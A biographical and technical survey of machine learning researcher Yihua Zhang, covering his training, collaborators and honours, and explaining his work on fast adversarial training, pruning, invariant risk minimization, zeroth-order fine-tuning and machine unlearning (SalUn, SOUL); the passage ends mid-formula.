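# Yihua Zhang: a research career in robust machine learning and machine unlearning

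## Education, internships, collaborators and stated aims

Yihua Zhang is a machine learning researcher who mainly studies how to make models withstand deliberate attempts to fool them and how to remove unwanted data, concepts or abilities from trained models. He began working on both problems as a doctoral student of Sijia Liu at Michigan State University (MSU). Nearly all of his papers are joint work. He was joint first author of Fast-BAT, a faster way of training image classifiers to resist attacks, and first author of UnlearnCanvas, a collection of stylized images for testing whether a model has lost a concept. He was third author of SalUn, a removal method that changes only selected weights of a network.

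Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data, or a chosen concept or ability, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. Li's University of Virginia lecture slides, *Trustworthy Machine Unlearning*, start from the right of data owners to have their data deleted and give the example of a model that has learned where a person lives. The model will recite the address on request, but after unlearning it should answer that it does not know.

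The usual notation splits the training data D into a forget set D_f, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set D_r, on which the model should work as well as before. Exact unlearning discards the old model and trains a new one on D_r alone. Li calls this the gold standard, but it takes a great deal of compute for a large model. Approximate methods try to make the existing model behave like the retrained one with far less compute. For concepts and abilities, there is often no retrained model to compare with, because nobody can list every training image that taught a model a certain painter's style. Researchers then have to judge the altered model by what it still does.

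Much of Zhang's unlearning work concerns diffusion models, which generate images, usually guided by a text prompt. A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise that has been added to images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and subtracts its predictions over many steps. Unlearning that aims to stop such a model from producing a given style, object or kind of content is called concept erasure.

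An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model fail. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example is x + δ, where the change δ stays within a small bound ε but causes the classifier to mislabel the image. Adversarial training uses such inputs to teach a model to withstand them. The idea also applies to unlearning, because an altered prompt may cause a model to produce an image it was supposed to be unable to make.

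### Education and internships

According to his *CV*, Zhang studied mechanical engineering at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China from 2015 to 2019, earning a B.Eng. He held a National Scholarship in 2016 and 2017. His first listed research post was an internship of about eight months at JD AI Research, part of the Chinese online retailer JD, starting in January 2021. There he worked on the robustness and fairness of systems for face recognition, object detection and reading text in images. His job included releasing the new algorithms to the company for internal use or for the APIs it sells.

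Zhang began his doctorate at Michigan State in 2022. Liu still counts three papers from that year, all co-authored by Zhang, among his group's most representative. Two are on adversarial training and one is on pruning, the removal of weights that a network can do without. Zhang groups his doctoral research into trustworthy machine learning, scalable machine learning and the development of basic algorithms. He lists unlearning under the first, alongside adversarial robustness, fairness and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model). The uses he notes for unlearning are addressing copyright infringement and removing harmful content.

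Zhang did three industry internships during his doctorate. From May to August 2023, he was an applied scientist intern at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, where he studied in-context learning in models that generate images. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its input, without changes to its weights. Zhang looked at how to design and train models for it and how well the ability generalizes.

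Zhang's internship at Cisco Research, from November 2023 to August 2024, was the closest to his main subject. He worked on efficient unlearning for large language models, diffusion models and mixture-of-experts models. Mixture-of-experts models pass each input through only a few of their many sub-networks, which makes unlearning awkward because a change to the model can also change which sub-networks handle an input. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) later proposed an unlearning method for these models.

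In September 2024 Zhang moved to Meta AI as a research scientist intern. He worked on multi-agent systems for recommendation, the choice of products or posts to show a user, which is a topic far from unlearning. Judging by its subject and timing, *ReasonRec* (Zhang, Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) probably came out of this internship. Zhang is the first of its thirteen authors, and it was published in the Findings of ACL 2026, a companion volume to the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' conference.

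ReasonRec is a recommendation agent built around a vision-language model, that is, a model that takes in both pictures and text. It works in three stages:

1. **Observe.** A pretrained vision-language encoder turns the available images and text into a form that the model can reason over.
2. **Deliberate.** The model treats the recommendation as a reasoning problem, writes out intermediate steps and estimates how uncertain its prediction is. Its training makes the reasoning progressively harder, with the aim of coping better with users about whom the system knows little.
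3. **Act.** The agent either answers or hands the query to a small, conventional recommendation model.

In its last stage, ReasonRec passes uncertain or difficult queries from the language model to small models. This is unusual, because systems that combine a small model with a large one commonly have the small one handle easy queries and pass hard ones to the large one. ReasonRec's approach makes sense if the small models do better where a language model has little to reason about, and it also saves time.

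Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested the agent on five real-world datasets and four tasks: predicting the next item in a sequence, direct recommendation, predicting clicks and generating explanations. It beat earlier multimodal recommenders by more than 30% in relative terms on the main ranking measures. One of these, HR@5, is how often the right item appears among the top five suggestions, so a relative gain of 30% would raise a hit rate of 10% to 13%. The agent could delegate up to 35% of queries without losing accuracy. These results are good for a recommender, but they are weaker evidence of interpretability, the paper's other aim, because a ranking score measures whether the system chose the right item and cannot establish that the written reasoning is why it did so.

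Zhang's current position is uncertain. The last dated confirmation of his status is from May 2025, when the MSU College of Engineering (2025) named him among its doctoral prizewinners, with a medal to wear at graduation. His CV still lists both the doctorate and the Meta internship as under way, but its newest entries date from 2024 and it gives no graduation date. The ACL Anthology lists two 2026 papers by Zhang, both co-authored with Liu, but joint papers often appear well after a student has left, so they do not show where he works now.

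### The OPTML group

Liu's group, OPTML (Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning), gives its long-term objective as "Making AI systems scalable and trustworthy". These two aims explain much of the range of Zhang's papers. The group works on both more efficient training and safer models, often with the same people and the same mathematics.

Sijia Liu has supervised Zhang throughout. After a doctorate at Syracuse University in 2016 and a postdoctoral post at the University of Michigan, Liu spent three years as a research staff member at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, then joined Michigan State as an assistant professor in January 2021. According to his CV, dated April 2026, he has been an associate professor since July 2025 and is still an affiliated professor at the MIT-IBM lab. Schmidt Sciences' *Sijia Liu*, a funder's profile, lists him as Red Cedar Distinguished Associate Professor. Zhang's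 choice of topics was partly the group's, since two of Liu's awards from 2024 support work on subjects that Zhang also pursued. A National Science Foundation CAREER award supports work on zeroth-order optimization, which estimates gradients from changes in the loss without backpropagation, and an Amazon Research Award supports a project on unlearning in generative AI.

He was also one of the group's most frequent contributors. Zhang co-authored six of the ten papers that Liu selects as representative of its work, and was joint first author of two. He was student chair of three editions of New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, a workshop series that Liu founded.

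Three fellow students recur on his papers.

Jinghan Jia co-wrote three of the five papers that the ACL Anthology lists for Zhang. Jia works on unlearning, adversarial robustness, AI for code and optimization without gradients, according to Jia's home page. In April 2026, while Jia was still a doctoral student under Liu, the MSU College of Engineering gave Jia its top doctoral research prize, which Zhang had won the year before (*College recognizes excellence in doctoral research, graduate achievement and research communication*, 2026).

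Chongyu Fan, joint first author of SalUn, attended the same Chinese university as Zhang. According to Fan's CV, Fan completed a bachelor's degree there in June 2024 and began a doctorate under Liu that August. SalUn appeared at ICLR that spring, while Fan was still an undergraduate. Fan's home page lists unlearning and efficient reasoning as current interests.

Yimeng (Damon) Zhang completed a doctorate under Liu in 2025 and is now an applied scientist at Amazon, working on AI agents that handle several kinds of input, according to Yimeng's home page. In the group, Yimeng researched attacks on diffusion models, defences against them and efficient training.

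Yihua Zhang and coauthor Yimeng Zhang both appear as "Y. Zhang" in the group's publication lists, often on the same paper. Yimeng Zhang lists UnlearnCanvas under "Y. Zhang, C. Fan, Y. Zhang"; the full names in the OPTML Group's code repository show that the first is Yihua and the third Yimeng. On *To Generate or Not?*, a 2024 paper about attacks on unlearned diffusion models, Yimeng is joint first author and Yihua is fifth. The two share first authorship on a 2023 paper about pruning datasets. CSAuthors' page *Yihua Zhang* carries a warning that it mixes papers by several people with the same or a similar name, so its contents and any publication count drawn from it need checking before they are attributed to this Zhang.

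### Honours

Zhang's best-documented award is the 2024 IBM PhD Fellowship, which supports doctoral students working on subjects that interest the company, including AI, security, semiconductors and quantum computing. Mroczek (2025), in *IBM Fellowship to spur MSU research in trustworthy AI*, reports that IBM chose 24 people from several hundred applications from 76 universities in 11 countries. Each fellowship is worth $40,000, and recipients must be within two years of graduating.

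In 2025 Zhang won first place in the Fitch H. Beach Award, which the MSU College of Engineering describes as its most prestigious graduate research prize. Each department's faculty nominates one student, and judges evaluate the nominees' records and research presentations. Zhang's competitors included students of chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering. First place came with a $2,000 stipend.

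A year earlier MLCommons, a consortium best known for its benchmarks of machine learning hardware and software, had chosen Zhang from more than 170 applicants as one of its 41 Rising Stars. The programme selects junior researchers whose work combines machine learning and computer systems, based as much on promise as on finished results. Its main benefit is the chance to make contacts, and the group met for a workshop at the chip maker Nvidia's headquarters. The biography that accompanied the award described optimization theory as the centre of Zhang's research, which he applies to robustness, privacy, copyright protection and efficiency.

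That biography also credits him with a Best Paper Runner-Up Award at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, for a paper on spreading adversarial training over many machines. Zhang was its third author, after two joint first authors. He also lists conference awards for careful peer review, as a NeurIPS Top Reviewer in 2022 and 2023 and a CVPR Outstanding Reviewer in 2023.

### Public statements on AI

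Zhang made his one notable public statement about the future of AI in March 2025, in the university's announcement of the IBM fellowship. He told Mroczek, "We must take transformative AI seriously and plan ahead," and named aligning AI with human values as the key challenge. He said his own goal was to build powerful AI that people can trust, that follows rules and that stays "ethically aligned as it evolves". In the same article, he welcomed industry's emphasis on trustworthy machine learning.

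Transformative AI usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Zhang did not define the term or say when such AI would arrive or whose values should count. A scholarship press release would not be expected to cover these questions, and it would be a mistake to read a worked-out position into it. His statement still goes a step beyond the aims of his group. The OPTML Group writes about making a system such as a self-driving car safe before it leaves the laboratory, whereas Zhang spoke of systems that keep changing and have to stay aligned as they do.

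His research relates to only part of that goal. Unlearning can help enforce a rule once someone has decided what a model should not know or produce, and adversarial training can make a model's behaviour harder to subvert, but neither method determines what the rules should be. Zhang's listed talks are also technical. He has given tutorials on optimization at the AAAI conference, and in 2022 he spoke at the annual meeting of INFORMS, the operations research society, on bilevel optimization as a basis for robust deep learning. In bilevel optimization, one optimization problem depends on the solution of another.

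## Optimization methods for robust and efficient training

Zhang's first papers at Michigan State were about how to train models, and several treat training as a bilevel problem. The approach grew out of adversarial training, where each update to the model depends on first solving a smaller problem, which is to find the input that fools the model.

### Adversarial training and its shortcuts

Adversarial training sets a defender, who chooses the model's weights θ, against an attacker, who chooses a change δ to each training image x with label y. Madry and colleagues formalized it in 2018 as a min-max problem:

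min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in C of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here ℓ is the training loss and C is the set of permitted changes, which usually allows no pixel to change by more than ε. The defender minimizes the average loss on the worst inputs that the attacker can find.

No one can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into C and repeats. Each step requires one forward-backward pass through the network, so with seven steps a single weight update needs eight forward-backward passes instead of one. One team used 128 GPUs to train an ImageNet classifier this way.

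Fast-AT, which Wong and colleagues introduced in 2020, creates each attack in one large step from a random starting point, using only the sign of each pixel's gradient. This works while the loss is close to linear over the permitted range. But training can make the loss so curved that one large step misses attacks that several small steps would find. The model then looks robust during training but has lost its resistance to stronger attacks. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, becomes more likely as ε grows. The variant Fast-AT-GA discourages it by penalizing differences between the gradients at an image and at a randomly shifted copy, but it takes more time and somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

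### Fast-BAT

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, asked what problem Fast-AT was actually solving. Guanhua Zhang was the other joint first author, and the paper appeared at ICML 2022. It gives the attacker and the defender separate objectives:

- **Upper problem (defender):** min over θ of E[ ℓ_tr(θ, x + δ*(θ), y) ]
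- **Lower problem (attacker):** δ*(θ) = argmin over δ in C of ℓ_atk(θ, δ)

Setting ℓ_atk = −ℓ_tr recovers the min-max problem. The lower problem is still hard, so their method, Fast-BAT, replaces the attacker's loss with a straight-line approximation around a starting point z. It also adds a quadratic penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from z:

δ*(θ) = argmin over δ in C of [ (δ − z)ᵀ∇ℓ_atk(θ, z) + (λ/2)‖δ − z‖² ]

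This version has an exact solution:

δ*(θ) = P_C( z − (1/λ)∇ℓ_atk(θ, z) )

The attack takes one gradient step of size 1/λ, and P_C clips the result to the permitted range. Replacing the gradient with its sign gives Fast-AT's attack.

The difference matters when the defender updates the weights. The best attack depends on θ, so the full derivative of the defender's loss has two parts:

dℓ_tr/dθ = ∇_θ ℓ_tr + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δ ℓ_tr

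The factor dδ*/dθ, the implicit gradient, measures how the attack shifts when the weights change. A sign function is flat almost everywhere, so in Fast-AT this factor is zero and the defender treats the attack as fixed. Fast-BAT keeps it. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula from the optimality conditions for constrained problems, then simplify it by assuming that the attack loss has no curvature in δ:

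(dδ*/dθ)ᵀ = −(1/λ) ∇_θδ ℓ_atk · H_C

∇_θδ ℓ_atk is the matrix of mixed second derivatives. H_C is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each pixel strictly inside its limits and a 0 for each pixel at a limit, because a clipped pixel stays the same when the weights change slightly. Each update is an ordinary adversarial training step plus a correction with its own learning rate.

The correction is useful because the attack is approximate. If an attacker solved the original min-max problem exactly, each pixel would be either at a limit or at a point where the loss is flat, and the second term would be zero. The optimality conditions in the paper's proof imply this, although an appendix to the paper argues that the term is generally nonzero even then. Fast-BAT's one-step attack leaves some pixels between their limits at points where the loss still has a slope, so the term is not zero.

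The main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and an 18-layer ResNet. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Robust" means accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, at the same ε as in training.

| Method | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Robust, ε = 16/255 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 81.43 | 47.05 | 61.55 | 22.99 | 121.5 |
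| Fast-AT | 82.39 | 41.87 | 44.15 | 12.49 | 7.7 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.71 | 43.24 | 58.29 | 17.97 | 25.1 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97 | 45.19 | 68.16 | 18.79 | 20.5 |

Fast-BAT took nearly three times as long as Fast-AT but about a sixth as long as seven-step PGD, which was the most robust. Fast-BAT's clearest gain was at the larger ε, where it kept far more clean accuracy than the other fast methods. On ImageNet, with a much smaller ε of 2/255, its robust accuracy was only 1.2 points higher than Fast-AT's, and its clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower.

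The result depends partly on the starting point, z. Fast-BAT works best when z comes from a gradient step, and with random noise as z, its clean accuracy at ε = 16/255 fell to 43.42%. Two-step PGD is therefore a fairer comparison than Fast-AT. Its clean accuracy at that ε, 68.04%, matched Fast-BAT's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 15.40%. This suggests that the implicit gradient adds robustness but does not prevent catastrophic overfitting by itself.

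The convergence theory assumes that the training loss is smooth in the weights, and that the error from estimating gradients on small batches has bounded variance and a bias that shrinks fast enough. Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient falls at a rate of 1/√T over T updates. If the bias does not shrink, the theory guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. It does not guarantee that the trained model will withstand any given attack. The smoothness assumption is also hard to reconcile with the argument for ignoring curvature, which relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear in their inputs, because such networks have kinks. In practice, including curvature raised robust accuracy under PGD only from 48.83% to 49.13% at ε = 8/255 and added about a third to the training time.

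*Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) also treated catastrophic overfitting as a bilevel problem. AdvUnlearn later applied adversarial training to concept erasure.

### Spreading the work over many machines

Another way to shorten adversarial training is to split the work across multiple computers. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2022), which won the UAI runner-up award, takes this approach. The first Zhang listed is Gaoyuan Zhang, not Yihua, and he shares first authorship with Songtao Lu.

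Each machine creates adversarial examples from its own share of the images and computes a gradient, and the machines combine their gradients. The combined batches are very large, which leaves fewer updates per pass through the data and hurts accuracy. To counter this, the method scales the learning rate separately for each layer of the network.

On ImageNet, going from 6 GPUs to 36 cut the time per pass from 6,022 to 1,960 seconds, about a threefold speedup. The speedup fell short of sixfold mainly because communication between machines took 898 of the 1,960 seconds. Clean accuracy rose from 62.70% to 63.75%, while robust accuracy fell from 40.38% to 38.45%. Without the layer-wise learning rates, clean accuracy was 57.09% and robust accuracy was 34.02%. The paper also proves convergence at a rate of 1/√T, up to errors from batch size, gradient compression and imperfect attacks. The proof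 assumes that the attacker's problem has a single, well-shaped peak, which a deep network does not guarantee unless the training adds a term to enforce it.

### Pruning as a bilevel problem

Pruning has the same nested structure, because choosing which weights to keep must account for how those weights will adapt to the choice. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a small subnetwork, or "winning ticket", that can match the whole network when trained alone. The standard way to find one is iterative magnitude pruning, which removes some of the smallest weights, resets the others to early values, retrains and repeats. It works well but is slow. One-shot methods prune only once and usually lose accuracy.

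Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Model Pruning via Bi-level Optimization*, proposed a method called BiP. Yihua Zhang and Yuguang Yao were joint first authors. BiP uses a mask m, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights stay:

- **Upper problem (pruning):** min over m of ℓ(m ⊙ θ*(m)), with at most k ones in m
- **Lower problem (retraining):** θ*(m) = argmin over θ of ℓ(m ⊙ θ) + (γ/2)‖θ‖²

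The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and γ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. An implicit gradient normally requires second derivatives and inverting a very large matrix. Because the mask and weights enter the loss only as a product, and the paper again assumes zero curvature, the gradient for the mask reduces to (θ* − (1/γ) m ⊙ g) ⊙ g, where g is the ordinary gradient of the loss at the masked weights. BiP alternates between a step on the weights and a step on the mask, using different batches of data, and keeps the k entries with the highest scores.

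The zero-curvature assumption is harder to justify for BiP than for Fast-BAT. A ReLU network is piecewise linear in its inputs but not in all its weights at once, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. Support for BiP therefore comes mostly from its experimental results.

For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, BiP took 86 minutes to find a winning ticket with 89% of the weights removed, while iterative magnitude pruning took 620 minutes to reach 87%. Both matched the full network's accuracy of 94.77%. BiP's running time stays about the same as the pruning target rises because it prunes directly to the target. On CIFAR-100, it found a winning ticket in a 20-layer ResNet with 49% of the weights removed, where iterative pruning found none. For the same network on CIFAR-10, iterative pruning reached 74% and BiP only 67%. The gap between methods narrowed when they had to remove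 whole filters, a kind of pruning that ordinary hardware can exploit more easily. Zhang and colleagues left measurements of actual hardware acceleration to future work.

### Invariant risk minimization

A classifier can learn a shortcut that holds in its training data and fails elsewhere. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to prevent this by training on several "environments" in which the shortcut has different strengths. It looks for features of the input on which one classifier can be the best possible in every environment at once. This is a bilevel problem, with the features at the upper level and the best classifiers at the lower. The common simplified version, IRMv1, adds up a penalized loss for each environment e:

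min over θ of Σₑ [ ℓₑ(θ) + γ‖∇_w ℓₑ(w ∘ θ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here w is the classifier on top of the features that θ computes. If w is optimal in an environment, the gradient and the penalty there are both zero.

In the usual test, Colored-MNIST, a model has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each digit also has a colour that disagrees with its label with probability β. Colour predicts the label well in the training environments, where β is 0.1 and 0.2, but is usually wrong in the test environment, where β is 0.9.

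In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (ICLR 2023), first author Yihua Zhang, Sharma and colleagues found two problems with this practice. The first was batch size. Earlier work had used all 50,000 training images in every update, which can trap a model in a poor solution. Batches of about 1,000 raised the average accuracy of seven existing IRM methods from 67.02% to 68.44%, against a theoretical best of 75%, and removed most of the differences between them. Some of the field's apparent progress had come from methods coping better with an unsuitable batch size.

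Testing at a single value of β was also misleading. At β = 0.9, IRM-Game beat a newer method, Fishr, which beat IRMv1. Below β = 0.4, the order reversed. Zhang and colleagues instead tested at 19 values from 0.05 to 0.95 and reported the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst cases. Ordinary training averaged 49.19% with a gap of 90.72 points, while IRMv1 with small batches averaged 68.33% with a gap of 2.04.

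The paper's own method, BLOC-IRM, finds the best classifier for each environment, averages them, and trains the features so that the average works well in all of them. It had the highest average accuracy on the datasets tested. On PACS and VLCS, two collections of more realistic images, it beat ordinary training by only about 0.4 points, roughly as much as results varied between repeated runs, and most other IRM methods did worse than ordinary training. The paper's criticism of earlier tests is therefore better supported than the benefit of its method. Later work on invariance-regularized unlearning used the IRM penalty.

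The OPTML Group presented a tutorial on bilevel machine learning at the AAAI conference in 2023.

### Training without backpropagation

Bilevel methods need more derivatives than ordinary training, whereas zeroth-order methods need none. They estimate a gradient from the loss at two nearby points. For a function f, weights x, a random direction u and a small distance μ, the estimate is:

ĝ = [ f(x + μu) − f(x − μu) ] / (2μ) · u

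For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 2x₂², the true gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 4). With μ = 0.1 and u = (1, −1), the two values are f(1.1, 0.9) = 2.83 and f(0.9, 1.1) = 3.23. Their difference divided by 2μ is −2, so the estimate is −2u = (−2, 2). This is a poor match for the true gradient, but a small step against it still lowers f. With u = (1, 1), the values are 3.63 and 2.43, and the estimate is (6, 6). The average of the two estimates is (2, 4), the true gradient.

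Two well-chosen directions are enough for two weights, but with random directions the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights divided by the number of directions. This is why the method long seemed hopeless for large networks. Fine-tuning is easier because a pretrained model starts close to a good solution. In 2023 Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned language models this way with MeZO, which uses one random direction per update and saves memory by not storing the intermediate results that backpropagation needs.

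In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared MeZO with four other zeroth-order methods, ordinary training, and a related technique called forward gradients. Yihua Zhang was one of four joint first authors. The tests covered five families of language models and tasks ranging from judging a sentence's sentiment to commonsense reasoning. They included both full fine-tuning and more efficient schemes such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

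The memory savings were large. Full fine-tuning of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, needed:

| Method | Peak memory | A100 GPUs | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order SGD (MeZO) | 64 GB | 1 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary SGD | 148 GB | 2 | 19.1 |
| Zeroth-order Adam | 158 GB | 2 | 11.5 |
| Ordinary Adam | 245 GB | 4 | 19.4 |

Part of the difference arises because the zeroth-order methods kept the whole model in 16-bit precision, while the ordinary methods loaded it in full precision. The time per update is also misleading on its own, because the accuracy tests used 20,000 updates for zeroth-order methods and 625 for ordinary methods. MeZO uses less memory, but at the speeds in the table it would take about 62 hours, compared with a little over 3 for ordinary SGD.

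The accuracy gap between zeroth-order and ordinary optimizers varied by task. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, OPT-13B with LoRA scored 87% with MeZO and 88% with ordinary SGD. On WinoGrande, a harder commonsense test, the best zeroth-order method reached 64.0% and ordinary Adam reached 68.9%. The gap was wider for Mistral-7B, at 69.5% against 76.9%.

Accuracy also depended on wording the task as text prediction, the format used in pretraining. Without this wording, MeZO's accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 89.4% to 79.2%, while ordinary SGD lost only 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that zeroth-order methods benefit particularly from matching the pretraining format. Their results on a second task, RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, do not support this, since ordinary SGD lost 9.5 points and MeZO lost 8.3.

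They also found ways to reduce the noise. Estimating the gradient separately for each of 26 blocks of a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, raised sentiment classification accuracy from 90.83% to 93.69%. Using the same number of estimates on the whole model at once gave only 91.28%.

The group's AAAI tutorial in February 2024 was on this subject, and Liu lists it as "Zeroth-Order Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and Emerging Applications in Foundation Models". The largest model in the benchmark is small by later standards. *DistZO2* (2025) reports that moving data between the GPU and the computer's main memory has made it possible to fine-tune models of up to 175 billion weights with 18 GB of GPU memory. Zeroth-order training also has a use besides saving memory, as *Downgrade to Upgrade* applies it to make unlearning harder to undo.

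## Methods for removing data and concepts from trained models

Zhang and his coauthors also treat unlearning as an optimization problem. Its two goals conflict, because many of the weights that store what a model learned from the forget set also serve the retain set. The usual compromise is to minimize a weighted sum:

min over θ of ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model loses the unwanted material, and the retain loss ℓ_r rises as the model gets worse at everything else. λ sets the weight given to the retain loss.

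### How the trials work

Researchers can compare unlearning methods for image classifiers directly with exact unlearning, using a retrained model as the reference. They train a model on all the data, choose a forget set, and apply each method to a copy of the model. The forget set can be a whole class of images or a random sample from all classes.

Zhang's group uses four scores from Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, a paper that Zhang did not co-write:

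- forget error, the percentage of the forget set that the model mislabels
- membership score, the percentage of the forget set that an attack judges to be absent from the training data
- accuracy on the retain set
- accuracy on new test images

An unlearned model should match the retrained model, which may have a low error on the forgotten data. A classifier retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 still labelled about 95% of the omitted images correctly, because they resemble images it had seen. A method that made the model mislabel all of them would therefore have failed to match the retrained model. The average gap is the mean absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models across the four scores.

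Most deployed systems have no retrained model to use as a reference. A company that cannot afford retraining cannot compare its unlearned model with a retrained one, or use one to tune the unlearning method's settings. The ranking of unlearning methods may also change with the model, dataset and forget set.

### SalUn: changing selected weights

SalUn limits the damage from unlearning by changing only the weights most closely tied to the forget set. Fan, Jiancheng Liu and colleagues (2023) presented it as a single approach for both classifiers and image generators. Zhang was the third author, and the paper was a spotlight at ICLR 2024.

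The method first computes the gradient of a forgetting loss at the original weights θₒ. For classifiers, this is the ordinary training loss on the forget set. A large gradient means that a small change to that weight would strongly affect how well the model fits the unwanted data. A threshold γ, usually the median gradient size, turns the gradients into a mask of ones and zeros:

m = 1 where |∇_θ ℓ_f(θₒ; D_f)| ≥ γ, and 0 elsewhere

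The unlearned model adds a change Δθ only where the mask is 1:

θ_u = m ⊙ (θₒ + Δθ) + (1 − m) ⊙ θₒ

Suppose a model has four weights, (2, −1, 0.5, 3), with gradient sizes of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 when SalUn computes its mask. The median size is 0.25, so the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0) and only the first two weights change. If the first unlearning step has gradients (0.3, −0.2, 0.8, 0.1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are (1.97, −0.98, 0.5, 3). The third weight stays the same despite having the largest gradient in this step, because SalUn computes the mask once, before unlearning starts.

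To find Δθ for a classifier, SalUn gives each image in the forget set a random wrong label y′ and trains on these images together with the correctly labelled retain set:

min over Δθ of E_{D_f}[ ℓ(θ_u; x, y′) ] + α E_{D_r}[ ℓ(θ_u; x, y) ]

A diffusion model has no labels to scramble, so SalUn changes what a prompt leads to. Let ε(xₜ | c) be the noise that the model predicts in a noisy image xₜ given the prompt c. SalUn pulls the prediction for the unwanted prompt c towards the prediction for a different prompt c′:

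min over Δθ of E[ ‖ε(xₜ | c′) − ε(xₜ | c)‖² ] + β ℓ_MSE(θ_u; D_r)

The second term is the usual diffusion training loss on the retain set. To remove nudity, Fan and colleagues used "a photo of a nude person" as c and "a photo of a person wearing clothes" as c′.

The main classifier trial used an 18-layer ResNet and a random 10% of CIFAR-10 as the forget set. Scores are in percent, and the gap is in percentage points:

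| Method | Forget error | Membership score | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact unlearning | 5.24 | 12.88 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 0 | 43.3 |
| SalUn | 2.85 | 14.39 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 1.15 | 2.7 |
| Sparsity-based unlearning | 4.19 | 9.84 | 97.74 | 91.59 | 2.26 | 2.4 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 0.69 | 1.70 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 4.12 | 0.1 |
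| Random labels without a mask | 7.61 | 37.36 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 7.15 | 2.6 |

SalUn came closest to matching a retrained model, in about a sixteenth of the time retraining took. With half the data in the forget set, its average gap from the retrained model was 2.65 points, against 3.72 for the next best method. The abstract's "0.2% gap" matches only the forget error in this harder test, where retain accuracy was 5.7 points below the retrained model's. The average gap was larger on harder datasets, at 7.54 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.10 on Tiny ImageNet. When Fan and colleagues removed 10% of CIFAR-10 five times in a row, which is closer to how deletion requests arrive in practice, the gap never exceeded 1.75 points.

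How much SalUn's mask helps depends on the unlearning method it is applied to. It cut the gap for random labelling from 7.15 to 1.15 points but barely changed the gap for gradient ascent (4.12 to 4.06). There is also doubt about why it works. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) compared masks using equal amounts of computation and found that the choice of weights did not explain whether a class remained recoverable from the network's internal representations. About 92% of the forgetting gradient's energy was already in the late layers before any masking. SalUn may therefore improve a model's outputs without identifying where the model stores a class.

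For image generation, Fan and colleagues used SalUn to remove each of ten object classes in turn from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. When the model was prompted for the removed class, a separate classifier did not recognize that class in 99.82% of the images. The figures for two earlier concept erasure methods, ESD and Forget-Me-Not, were 99.40% and 42.54%. SalUn also had the best average image quality on the other classes. On prompts known to elicit nudity, it had the fewest detections for every body part that an automatic detector looked for. Retraining Stable Diffusion was too expensive, so these results could not be compared with those of a model retrained without the removed content. The tests also used ordinary prompts, and later attacks tested how well the erasure lasts.

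### SOUL: choosing the optimizer

Work on unlearning in language models had concentrated on the choice of forget loss. In *SOUL* (EMNLP 2024), Jinghan Jia, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the optimizer matters too. Jia was first author and Zhang second.

Their starting point was influence unlearning, an older method that estimates the retrained weights without retraining. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and asks how the trained model would shift if the weights of the forget set fell to 0. A first-order approximation gives:

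θ_retrained ≈ θₒ + H⁻¹ g_f

Here g_f is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Jia and colleagues noticed that this formula has the same form as a step of Newton's method, θ − η H⁻¹ g, taken uphill on the forget set. One such step is too crude for a language model, so SOUL takes many small ones.

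Inverting H is impossible at this scale. SOUL instead uses Sophia, an existing optimizer that keeps one curvature estimate per weight:

θ ← θ ± η · clip( m / max(γh, ϵ), 1 )

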